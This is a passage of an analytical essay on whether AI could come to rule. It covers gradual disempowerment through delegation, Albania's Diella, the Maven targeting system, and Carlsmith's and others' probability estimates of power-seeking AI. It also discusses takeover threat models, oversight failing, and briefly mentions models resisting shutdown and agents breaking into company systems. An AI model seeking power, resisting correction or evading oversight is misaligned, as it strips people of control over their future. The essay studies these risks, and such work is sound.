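None of this help has to amount to steering the AI to power, as claim B requires. A person who took the AI's money knowing what it planned would be an accomplice, but would be following instructions rather than directing the plan. The AI's dependence on people limits what it could do and gives them many chances to refuse, but it doesn't give the developers a veto. People would also be unlikely to refuse if the AI broke no laws and did its work so well that they preferred to leave more and more decisions to it.

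## Rule that comes from handing decisions to machines

If people put an AI in charge, it could rule without wanting power or being able to seize it. People could permanently hand over decisions simply because machines make them well. This could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the fullest version of this argument. They ask why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter even more that the institutions have never been able to run without people. Slightly rearranged, their argument runs as follows:

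1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, largely because they need human work and thought.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of this work.
3. Companies, governments and individuals that refuse the substitute will lose ground to those that accept it.
4. So these institutions will come to need people much less, and people will lose most of their means of steering them.
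5. When one institution drifts away from what people want, it tends to pull the others with it.
6. So people could permanently lose control of their future, even if no AI ever tried to take it.

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century. A woman can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because she earns wages of her own. If machines did all the work, people would lose their wages and most of their influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people live well on dividends or state payments while most economic activity serves AI systems, and a severe one, in which machines outbid people for land and energy.

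Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A creed that ruined its followers would eventually have none left, which has limited how harmful a creed could become. AI systems can write, recommend and read texts themselves, so a harmful idea could keep spreading however much it hurt people. This is the hardest part of the argument to test, because culture also shapes what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. People whose AI companions had gradually changed their wishes might not feel that they had lost anything.

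A healthy institution may not be able to correct a failing one. If wages disappeared, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend for their money on a state that no longer relied on them for revenue. The companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying against the tax.

### A state that needs neither taxpayers nor soldiers

Suppose a government raises 100 billion a year, 80 billion of it from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. If everyone stopped work for a month to protest a cancelled election, the government would lose almost 7 billion. Its police and soldiers, who have relatives among the strikers, might refuse to clear the streets.

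Thirty years later, AI does most of the work. Government revenue has doubled to 200 billion, and all but 10 billion comes from the profits of automated companies. A month's strike now costs the government less than 1 billion. Drones patrol the streets, and unlike human police, they have no relatives among the strikers.

Nobody planned this. The treasury taxed profits because profits were growing, and the army bought drones because a neighbouring country had. Spending on schools no longer returns to the treasury as taxes from better-paid workers, so the case for it gets a little weaker in each year's budget.

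The nearest evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues note that these governments depend less on their citizens and can use their wealth to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. But Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a healthy democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it had oil. Governments also court the votes of pensioners, who do little paid work and don't serve in the army. So people can lose economic leverage and keep political power. However, neither example is as extreme as the situation in the argument, because Norway still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, courts and police.

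It is also unclear who would rule the country in the example. If the president cancels the election and the drones obey him, he rules, much as he would after the coups that Forethought describes. The public has lost control of the government to a human being. Machines would rule only if the president could no longer make decisions without them. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A president who needed one AI to explain the law and another to check the explanation would be in the same position as the ministers who can't refuse their adviser.

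### Earlier versions of the argument

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the idea of drift famous in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He quoted a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and was disturbed to learn that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski argued that people would become so dependent on machines that they had no practical choice except to accept the machines' decisions, and that in the end "turning them off would amount to suicide". He denied that people would hand over power on purpose or that machines would seize it.

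Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics, had already predicted machine rule in *March of the Machines* (1997). His reasoning was closer to Turing's. He argued that people dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so machines more intelligent than people will dominate people. Warwick's argument leaves out how power would pass to machines, which Kaczynski at least tries to explain.

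In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher used the word "algocracy" for government that relies on algorithms to structure decisions. He worried that public decisions would lose their legitimacy if citizens could neither understand them nor take part in them, even if the results were good. This danger doesn't require machines cleverer than people. For example, if a court decides bail using a score that no judge can explain, the defendant can't argue with anyone about the reasons for the decision.

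The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that the results might not stay good, because it is easier to train AI to achieve what people can measure than what they care about. A police force might get a system that reduces *reported* crime, partly by discouraging reports. As such systems improve, the figures get better while the people who read them understand less and less of what is going on.

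### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced the world's first AI minister, an avatar called Diella. IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* quotes him as saying that decisions on public tenders would leave the ministries and pass "into the hands of Diella". A machine with that power would decide which companies received a good deal of public money.

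Diella has never legally been a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree appointing the cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". The constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. Parliament did not appoint Diella either. According to Fortune (2025), it approved the cabinet's programme with 82 votes out of 140, in a vote the opposition boycotted.

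Nor does Diella seem to decide anything. It began as an assistant on the government's website, and Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, found that it was still a chatbot, with no public evidence that it made decisions on its own. (The court case concerns its face and voice, which belong to an actor who says she agreed to lend them only to the website.)

The government's later statements are much more modest than the original promise. In the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama presents a new procurement system in which Diella would collect each company's records from more than 40 public registers and supervise technical work such as evaluating bids. According to the same page, humans will still make the decisions, and Rama says the government is ready to *start* building the system. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale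 në prokurimet publique* reports that the economy minister hoped to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. Brojka (2026) concludes in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* that the country's ambition has outpaced the legal and technical foundations it would need.

If Diella started choosing contractors, people might still be ruling through it. In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril warns that a system nobody can audit would be ideal for corruption, because an official could alter its code or training data to favour a friend's company without leaving a trace. This is only a suspicion, but investigations into the agency that runs Diella give some reason to take it seriously. In December 2025 a court placed senior officials there under restrictions, including house arrest, during an investigation into alleged corruption. According to ABC Color's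 *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), the agency was still under investigation for alleged bid-rigging when Diella's first year ended.

Diella is therefore the reverse of the adviser whom ministers can't refuse. It has something like an office, and almost no power.

### A thousand targets in a day

Armies have gone further than Albania in handing decisions to machines. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

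Who decided on that strike, and on what basis, is only partly known. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

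A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, since many officers can work at once. But if the people who approved the strikes had no time to check the system's output, their approval was a formality, and the system had a large influence on who died.

Even so, Maven did not rule anyone. Commanders chose to fight the war at that speed and with that system, and they could have slowed down or stopped using it the next day. From what is known, people were exercising power through a machine, perhaps carelessly. The case does show that human approval can remain in the rules after it has stopped being much of a check, and that a developer may know little about how its own model is used.

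*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that human control has helped to prevent nuclear war because people sometimes refuse to do what is expected of them. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was a false alarm. An army that handed such decisions to machines would keep this protection only if the machines could disobey, or if people had enough time and knowledge to overrule them.

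### Whether people could take decisions back

The American army could stop using Maven, and a parliament can repeal a law that gives a decision to a machine. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. Depending on machines, or temporarily letting them make a decision, is not enough.

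Suppose a tax office replaces its 5,000 inspectors with an AI. During the first year, the minister could switch it off and call the inspectors back. After fifteen years, most of them have retired, nobody has trained successors, and the tax code has become so complicated that only the AI can apply it. The minister can still legally switch the AI off, but the government would then collect very little tax for several years.

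*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this loss of ability "enfeeblement" and notes that each small delegation behind it can seem rational on its own. The loss also speeds itself up. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once human deliberation looks inefficient, delegating more becomes rational, and people then get even less practice.

This makes reversal expensive but not impossible. Countries have rebuilt whole civil services after wars. The tax office could also have 200 inspectors keep practicing the work, as airlines expect their pilots to be able to fly without the autopilot. That would add a small cost each year, and the argument for lock-in is that anyone who paid it would lose out to competitors who didn't.

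Kulveit and colleagues think a company whose managers review every decision will lose to one that lets its AI act immediately. Military officers face the same pressure, since refusing a faster and cheaper weapon may look irresponsible. But governments already forbid companies to compete by employing children, and they could require every company to have people review its AI's decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests something similar for armies. Countries might agree to it because each benefits if its enemies keep people in control of their weapons. Such rules would have to require reviewers who can judge the machine's decisions, because a signature from someone who can't adds nothing.

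Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that machines will displace people so easily. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend a growing share of their work directing and checking AI, because companies will find AI they can't control too unreliable to be worth using.

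Slow adoption would give people time to respond, but they could still hand over control gradually, even over sixty years, and Kulveit and colleagues don't assume any sudden jump. Adoption has also been very fast at Anthropic, where Claude came to lead a large part of the research within months, though an AI company isn't a typical customer. The point about control is stronger, because a bank will soon notice if its AI loses money and will want to correct it. But the bank has much less reason to object if the AI makes money while making the financial system harder for anyone to understand.

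There are two other reasons to doubt that the process must run to its end. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume, openly or tacitly, that AI will keep progressing without a pause. If progress stalled while institutions still needed people for half their work, step 4 would not follow. There was no sign of a stall in December 2026. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. While that lasted, every institution would still contain people who could see what was happening and object to it, provided they kept their own judgement. According to the study, deferring to a chatbot isn't harmful in itself, but it can be if it leaves someone with a distorted view of reality or with values that aren't really theirs.

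### Many systems and no ruler

People could lose control for good without any machine gaining it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many agents. One system might set prices, another write laws and a third command drones, without any of them aiming to take control from people. People would be disempowered but have no ruler, as they would be by a market that no government could regulate.

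Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe is of this kind, so their argument supports human disempowerment better than it supports rule by an AI. It leads to rule only if the decisions end up with one AI, or with several that act together. This could happen if most institutions used copies of the same model, which might easily cooperate. A superintelligence could also replace the separate systems by being better at each job, and customers would have no reason to stop it.

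Concentration could equally leave people in charge. One of the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) imagines people delegating more and more decisions to tools from the two leading AI companies, which would increase the influence of the companies' owners. The owners would be the rulers if they understood what their systems were doing and could change it. If they only collected the profits and approved whatever the systems proposed, they would have no more control than Maven's operators had if they approved targets unchecked.

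### People who would choose machine rule

Some people think machines should rule. In a 2012 paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with a worldwide surveillance system and a large force of robots. It would prevent anyone from building more dangerous technology until people understood the risks better. Goertzel wanted it to be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence, and to give up power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

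The AI Nanny would rule in the full sense, since people would not get their power back even at the end. It is also a clear case of claim C, that an AI can rule only if someone built it to. Its inhibition against changing its goals would have the same drawback as the fixed part of LeCun's design.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, proposes no particular ruler. He thinks people should prepare for AI to succeed them, and should not resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave roughly this argument:

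1. Humanity has no single authority, and no agreement about how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.
5. So succession to AI, or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable.

Premise 4 repeats Warwick's inference, so it also needs something like the argument from competition to explain why power would move to the most intelligent. Premise 1 gives a reason to think that people would fail to stop the process, but no reason to welcome it. Sutton welcomes it because he sees AI systems as humanity's offspring, and good parents don't try to control their children for ever. This comparison assumes that AI systems would inherit something humans valued.

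Surveys suggest that less drastic proposals have some support. In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked people in 11 countries about replacing some of their members of parliament with an algorithm. About 51% of Europeans were in favour (66% in Spain), as were 75% of Chinese respondents, while around 60% of Americans and 69% of British respondents were against it. The question concerned only some seats in parliament, so those in favour may have been expressing irritation with politicians more than a wish for machine rule.

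Voters have been far less enthusiastic. Kayser-Bril reports that a candidate who called himself "AI-powered" won 99 votes out of about 36,000 in northern England in 2023. Another, who claimed to be putting AI directly on the ballot, won 327 out of 11,500 in the 2024 election for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming. Fringe candidates usually do badly, so these results are weak evidence of how people would vote if an AI had a long record of governing well.

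### When society chooses and the developers do not

Suppose a country votes to give an AI irrevocable authority over its laws. The AI's developers had built it to help accountants and opposed the idea. The AI would then rule without its developers' interference, but the design-choice view would still hold, because someone, in this case the voters, deliberately put the AI in charge.

Drift is different because it can produce an outcome that nobody chose, just as drivers can cause a traffic jam when each of them only chose to drive. If a thousand officials each gave one task to a machine, each would intend to delegate that task, not to be ruled. A defender of the design-choice view could say that society as a whole had made the choice, but then almost anything that people jointly cause would count as deliberate, including the traffic jam. Drift would be a counterexample to the design-choice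 view if it could realistically end with an AI in charge.

A country might also vote to let an AI govern for ten years and discover, when the term ended, that nobody else was able to govern. Since power that people can take back is not rule, the voters didn't choose to be ruled by the AI, even though they chose it to govern for a limited time.

People who see the danger and carry on are harder to classify. A minister who reads Kulveit and colleagues and automates the tax office anyway foresees the risk but doesn't intend the harm, so this case belongs with the omissions in claim D. Blame would be hard to assign. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, one expert held users mainly responsible for the loss of human autonomy because they delegate, while another held developers mainly responsible because they set the objectives and limits that determine how much autonomy people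 keep.

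## How the assumptions on each side combine

A superintelligence might lack either a reason to seize power or the means to do it, and people might catch a dangerous system in time. Any estimate of how likely machine rule is therefore has to combine several uncertain judgements, usually by giving each a probability and multiplying them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The paper considers AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could gain from power over people. A superintelligent agent would presumably have all three, but so might a system well short of superintelligence.

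| What happens by 2070 | Probability, if everything above it is true |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that don't avoid it but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
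| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth | 95% |

The product is about 5%. That figure includes doubt about whether anyone will build such systems and a judgement about how bad the result would be. To estimate the risk if they existed, we can leave out the top and bottom rows. The remaining four give 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.083, or about 8%, for permanent and unintended disempowerment. This is not quite the probability that an AI would rule, because power might end up scattered among many systems with different aims. The figure should probably be higher for a superintelligence, since Carlsmith expected more advanced systems to raise the risk.

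The two 40% estimates lower the total the most. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build a system that never sought power in any circumstances, but he was unsure how hard it would be to build one that behaved well in the circumstances it would actually meet. The other 40% is for the step from serious damage to disempowerment. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from the end of human control, but he thought a world that had let that much damage happen would already be in a dire position.

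In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the six separate figures unchanged. At the end of October 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future. This estimate has no deadline and covers more than power-seeking, so readers can't tell from it how far he has revised any particular premise.

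Carlsmith's main doubt about the premise on incentives was that collections of specialised programs might do most of the work, much as Drexler proposed. Companies now compete to sell agents that plan, which settles part of that question, so a reader in December 2026 might put the premise close to 100%. If the other figures stayed the same, the 8% would become about 10%.

### What multiplication can get wrong

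Multiplying the probabilities of ten premises, each 80% likely, gives only 11%. People seldom feel confident enough to give a premise 98%, so an author can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing the argument for it into enough steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith tried to guard against it by restating his six-premise argument with three premises, and again got about 5%. This was a weak check, as he partly acknowledged, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent. Short arguments can make a conclusion look too likely by hiding how many things must go wrong.

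Premises may also be true or false together. Suppose that future developers are equally likely to be careless or careful, and that a disaster requires three failures, each with a probability of 90% if the developers are careless and 10% if they are careful. The probability of disaster is then 36.5%. Multiplying the overall probability of each failure, 50%, gives only 12.5%. That figure is too low because one failure is a sign that the developers are careless, which raises the probability of a second to 82%.

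Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, since each of his probabilities is conditional on the earlier premises being true, but it is hard to do in practice. To judge his fifth premise, a reader has to imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then decide how much confidence that world's governments deserve.

A chain of premises also covers only one route to its conclusion. Carlsmith therefore regards his estimate as a lower bound, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises, such as power-seeking by a system built out of scientific curiosity. He left out cases in which AI gives power to the wrong people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another route, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economies and political systems until some event causes an irreversible collapse.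 Such a collapse would not necessarily leave an AI in charge. Handover is the more important omission for the question of whether AI could rule, and it can happen without any AI seeking power.

Carlsmith also says his estimate might be too high, because most of the people he discusses AI with are worried about it and because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

### How modest disagreements grow

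Suppose a sceptic subtracts 15 percentage points from each of the four premises that matter here, and a worried reader adds 15.

| Premise | Sceptic | Carlsmith | Worried reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build the systems | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| Safe ones much harder to build | 25% | 40% | 55% |
| Power-seeking does serious damage | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| The damage grows into permanent disempowerment | 25% | 40% | 55% |
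| All four | 2% | 8% | 23% |

Neither reader holds an extreme opinion on any item in the table, but the worried reader's total is 11 times the sceptic's. Carlsmith found a similar spread when he tried low and high values for all six of his premises. His totals ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Disagreements matter most where the probabilities are low. Raising an estimate from 25% to 55% more than doubles the overall probability, while raising one from 65% to 95% increases it by less than half. The sceptic and the worried reader should therefore focus mainly on whether engineers can build safe systems and whether people can stop the damage from spreading. These are the points LeCun is most confident about.

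One low estimate is also enough to make the total very low. Someone who gives only a 1% chance that safe systems are much harder to build, and accepts the rest of Carlsmith's figures, gets a total of 0.2%. To reach 50%, a reader would have to give each of the four premises about 84%. But 1% is itself a very confident claim about engineering that nobody has done yet, so the arithmetic doesn't make the sceptic right.

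### Which barrier would have to hold

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round. Instead of asking what must go wrong for AI to destroy humanity, the three philosophers ask what might save it. They describe four barriers:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
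- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable any system that wants to.

Humanity needs only one of these barriers to hold. The paper compares this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where the first heads saves everyone. Each probability in the table below is the chance that a barrier holds if the ones to its left have failed. The first total is the paper's. The second leaves out the two plateaus, because under either one, extremely powerful AI is never built.

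| Reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction | Chance if extremely powerful AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% | 81% |

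The pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Much of that gap comes from disagreement about the plateaus, and the ratio falls to 81 once extremely powerful AI exists. The moderate optimist's estimate rises from 6% to 25% in that case, so someone who finds the overall danger tolerable may do so only because they expect that nobody will build such an AI.

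These are probabilities of destruction, not of machine rule. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction. They do not count an AI that has political control over humanity but lets people run their own private lives. Such an AI would rule, so the autonomous-rule view predicts some of the futures in which humanity "survives". Their definition also includes disasters that people deliberately cause with AI, which the autonomous-rule view doesn't need. They look thousands of years ahead, whereas Carlsmith stopped at 2070.

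The long period explains much of their pessimism about oversight. A 0.1% chance of disaster each year becomes a 63% chance over a thousand years. AI could help make AI safer, but they expect dangerous abilities to get ahead of the safeguards from time to time, which would mean many times over thousands of years. The argument is persuasive only if the danger keeps returning. If people, or the systems they trusted, eventually learned to control each new AI before running it, the yearly risk could fall fast enough to keep the total risk small.

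Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that the moderate optimist underestimates the risk, because many methods of oversight would use AI to watch AI and so would fail if alignment had failed. If half of the chance of successful oversight depends on such methods, oversight has only a 25% chance of succeeding once alignment has failed, and the overall risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If some of the remaining methods depend on a successful ban, the risk rises to 10.4%. Cappelen and colleagues could answer that they had already asked for the chance of oversight *given* that the other barriers had failed. But their 50% was only an illustration, and Grossi gives a good reason not to treat it as a neutral starting point.

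One barrier can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same system. Grossi describes the reverse case, in which a frightened world tries to ban powerful AI and cuts research funding, so when somebody builds it anyway, the methods for controlling it are out of date.

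The list of barriers may also be too short. The philosopher Dung gives the example of a future with many superhuman AIs, some or all misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. He concludes that survival stories tend to overestimate the risk because they miss ways of surviving, and that chains like Carlsmith's tend to underestimate it because they miss ways of failing. He recommends using the two together as upper and lower bounds on the risk.

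Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and are willing to add a world of many AIs as a fifth story, but they doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. If you have allowed for illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, some other reason could still keep him away, but it probably won't. The comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because people have long experience of parties and none of living alongside a superintelligence. Grossi calculates that four more unknown barriers, each with a 50% chance of holding, would cut the moderate optimist's 6.25% to 0.4%.

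Dung's bounds are no more reliable than the guesses that go into them. Carlsmith's 8% and the moderate optimist's 25% cover different outcomes over different periods, so the true probability need not lie between them.

### What experts say

Experts disagree about the total even more than the imaginary readers do. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun puts it at effectively zero.

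The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Katja Grace and colleagues carried out in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025. They questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The answers depended heavily on the wording. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of every occupation being automated only by 2116.

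The same thing happened with the question closest to this dispute. Asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median respondent said 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. It should have been no higher than the first group's, since loss of control is only one way the outcome could happen. Mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Neither question distinguishes human extinction from people living under an AI's rule.

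Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning to ask about the assumptions behind such estimates, and 111 replied. About 37% agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives", and 35% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AIs. People who saw AI as a tool also tended to think that people can always turn it off and that others overstate the risks.

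Someone who accepts Russell's argument could still reject the statement about drives as worded, because his coffee robot has a reason to protect its errand but no drive that emerges spontaneously. Many respondents may not have known the argument, since 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Field found that the people least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Learning about the ideas may make people worry, but it is just as possible that worried people read about them. The safety researchers in the sample were the most sceptical about the off switch, but there were only about ten of them, and most came from a single fellowship programme.

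Discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two sides in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to look for the questions that divided them. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

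The two groups agreed more about the long run. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity very severe harm, such as a collapse in population or well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon the danger would come. One of the best short-term tests they found was whether an evaluator such as METR would discover by 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

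Nobody can check a probability of machine rule the way a weather forecaster can check a 10% chance of rain, by counting how often it rained on the days with that forecast. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't make someone good at predicting what governments will do with it, and people who answer surveys about AI risk may differ from those who ignore them. All three studies came before the agent incidents and mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some minds. The figures do show that the specialists have reached no consensus, so neither side can settle the matter by appealing to expert opinion.

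### What would count against each assumption

Evidence about the separate assumptions is more useful than another estimate of the overall risk. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power. Some of the worried researchers she interviewed said that experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern. Experiments and incidents since then have produced much more evidence to debate, including cases of models resisting shutdown and agents breaking into real companies' systems.

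To rule out an unintended takeover, a defender of the design-choice view needs only one of the table's assumptions about goals, engineering, capacity or correction, but it must hold in every case. Someone who expects a takeover by default needs all four opposing assumptions to hold together, while someone who claims only that it could happen needs them to hold together in one realistic case. Handover requires neither a motive nor the means to seize power, so it depends mainly on the last two rows of the table.

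| Subject | Design-choice view | What would count against it | Autonomous-rule view | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | A machine has no motive to control people unless someone gives it one | A model seeks control in many unrelated tasks, though nobody trained it to | Ordinary training can produce goals that make control worth seeking | Much more capable agents keep passing up real chances to gain power, even when they believe nobody is watching |
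| Engineering competence | Developers find and remove dangerous goals before they matter | Serious faults keep getting through careful tests as models improve | Developers will miss such a goal in at least one very capable system | Tests on each new model correctly predict how it behaves in unfamiliar situations |
| Capacity | An AI without human backing cannot win power and keep it | In realistic exercises, an AI gathers money, computers and helpers, and survives attempts to remove it | A superintelligence could overcome its dependence on people and its rivals | Defenders with weaker AI keep beating much stronger systems in such exercises |
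| Correction | People will notice a dangerous system and stop it in time | An agent hides what it is doing for months, or its owners cannot shut it down | Some failure will come too late or too fast for people to correct | Failures stay visible and grow slowly, and the repairs keep working on stronger models |
| Human choices | People give up important decisions only on purpose | An institution tries to take a decision back from an AI and finds that it can't | Competition and convenience can lead people to give up control without meaning to | Governments and companies regularly take decisions back, even when it costs them money |
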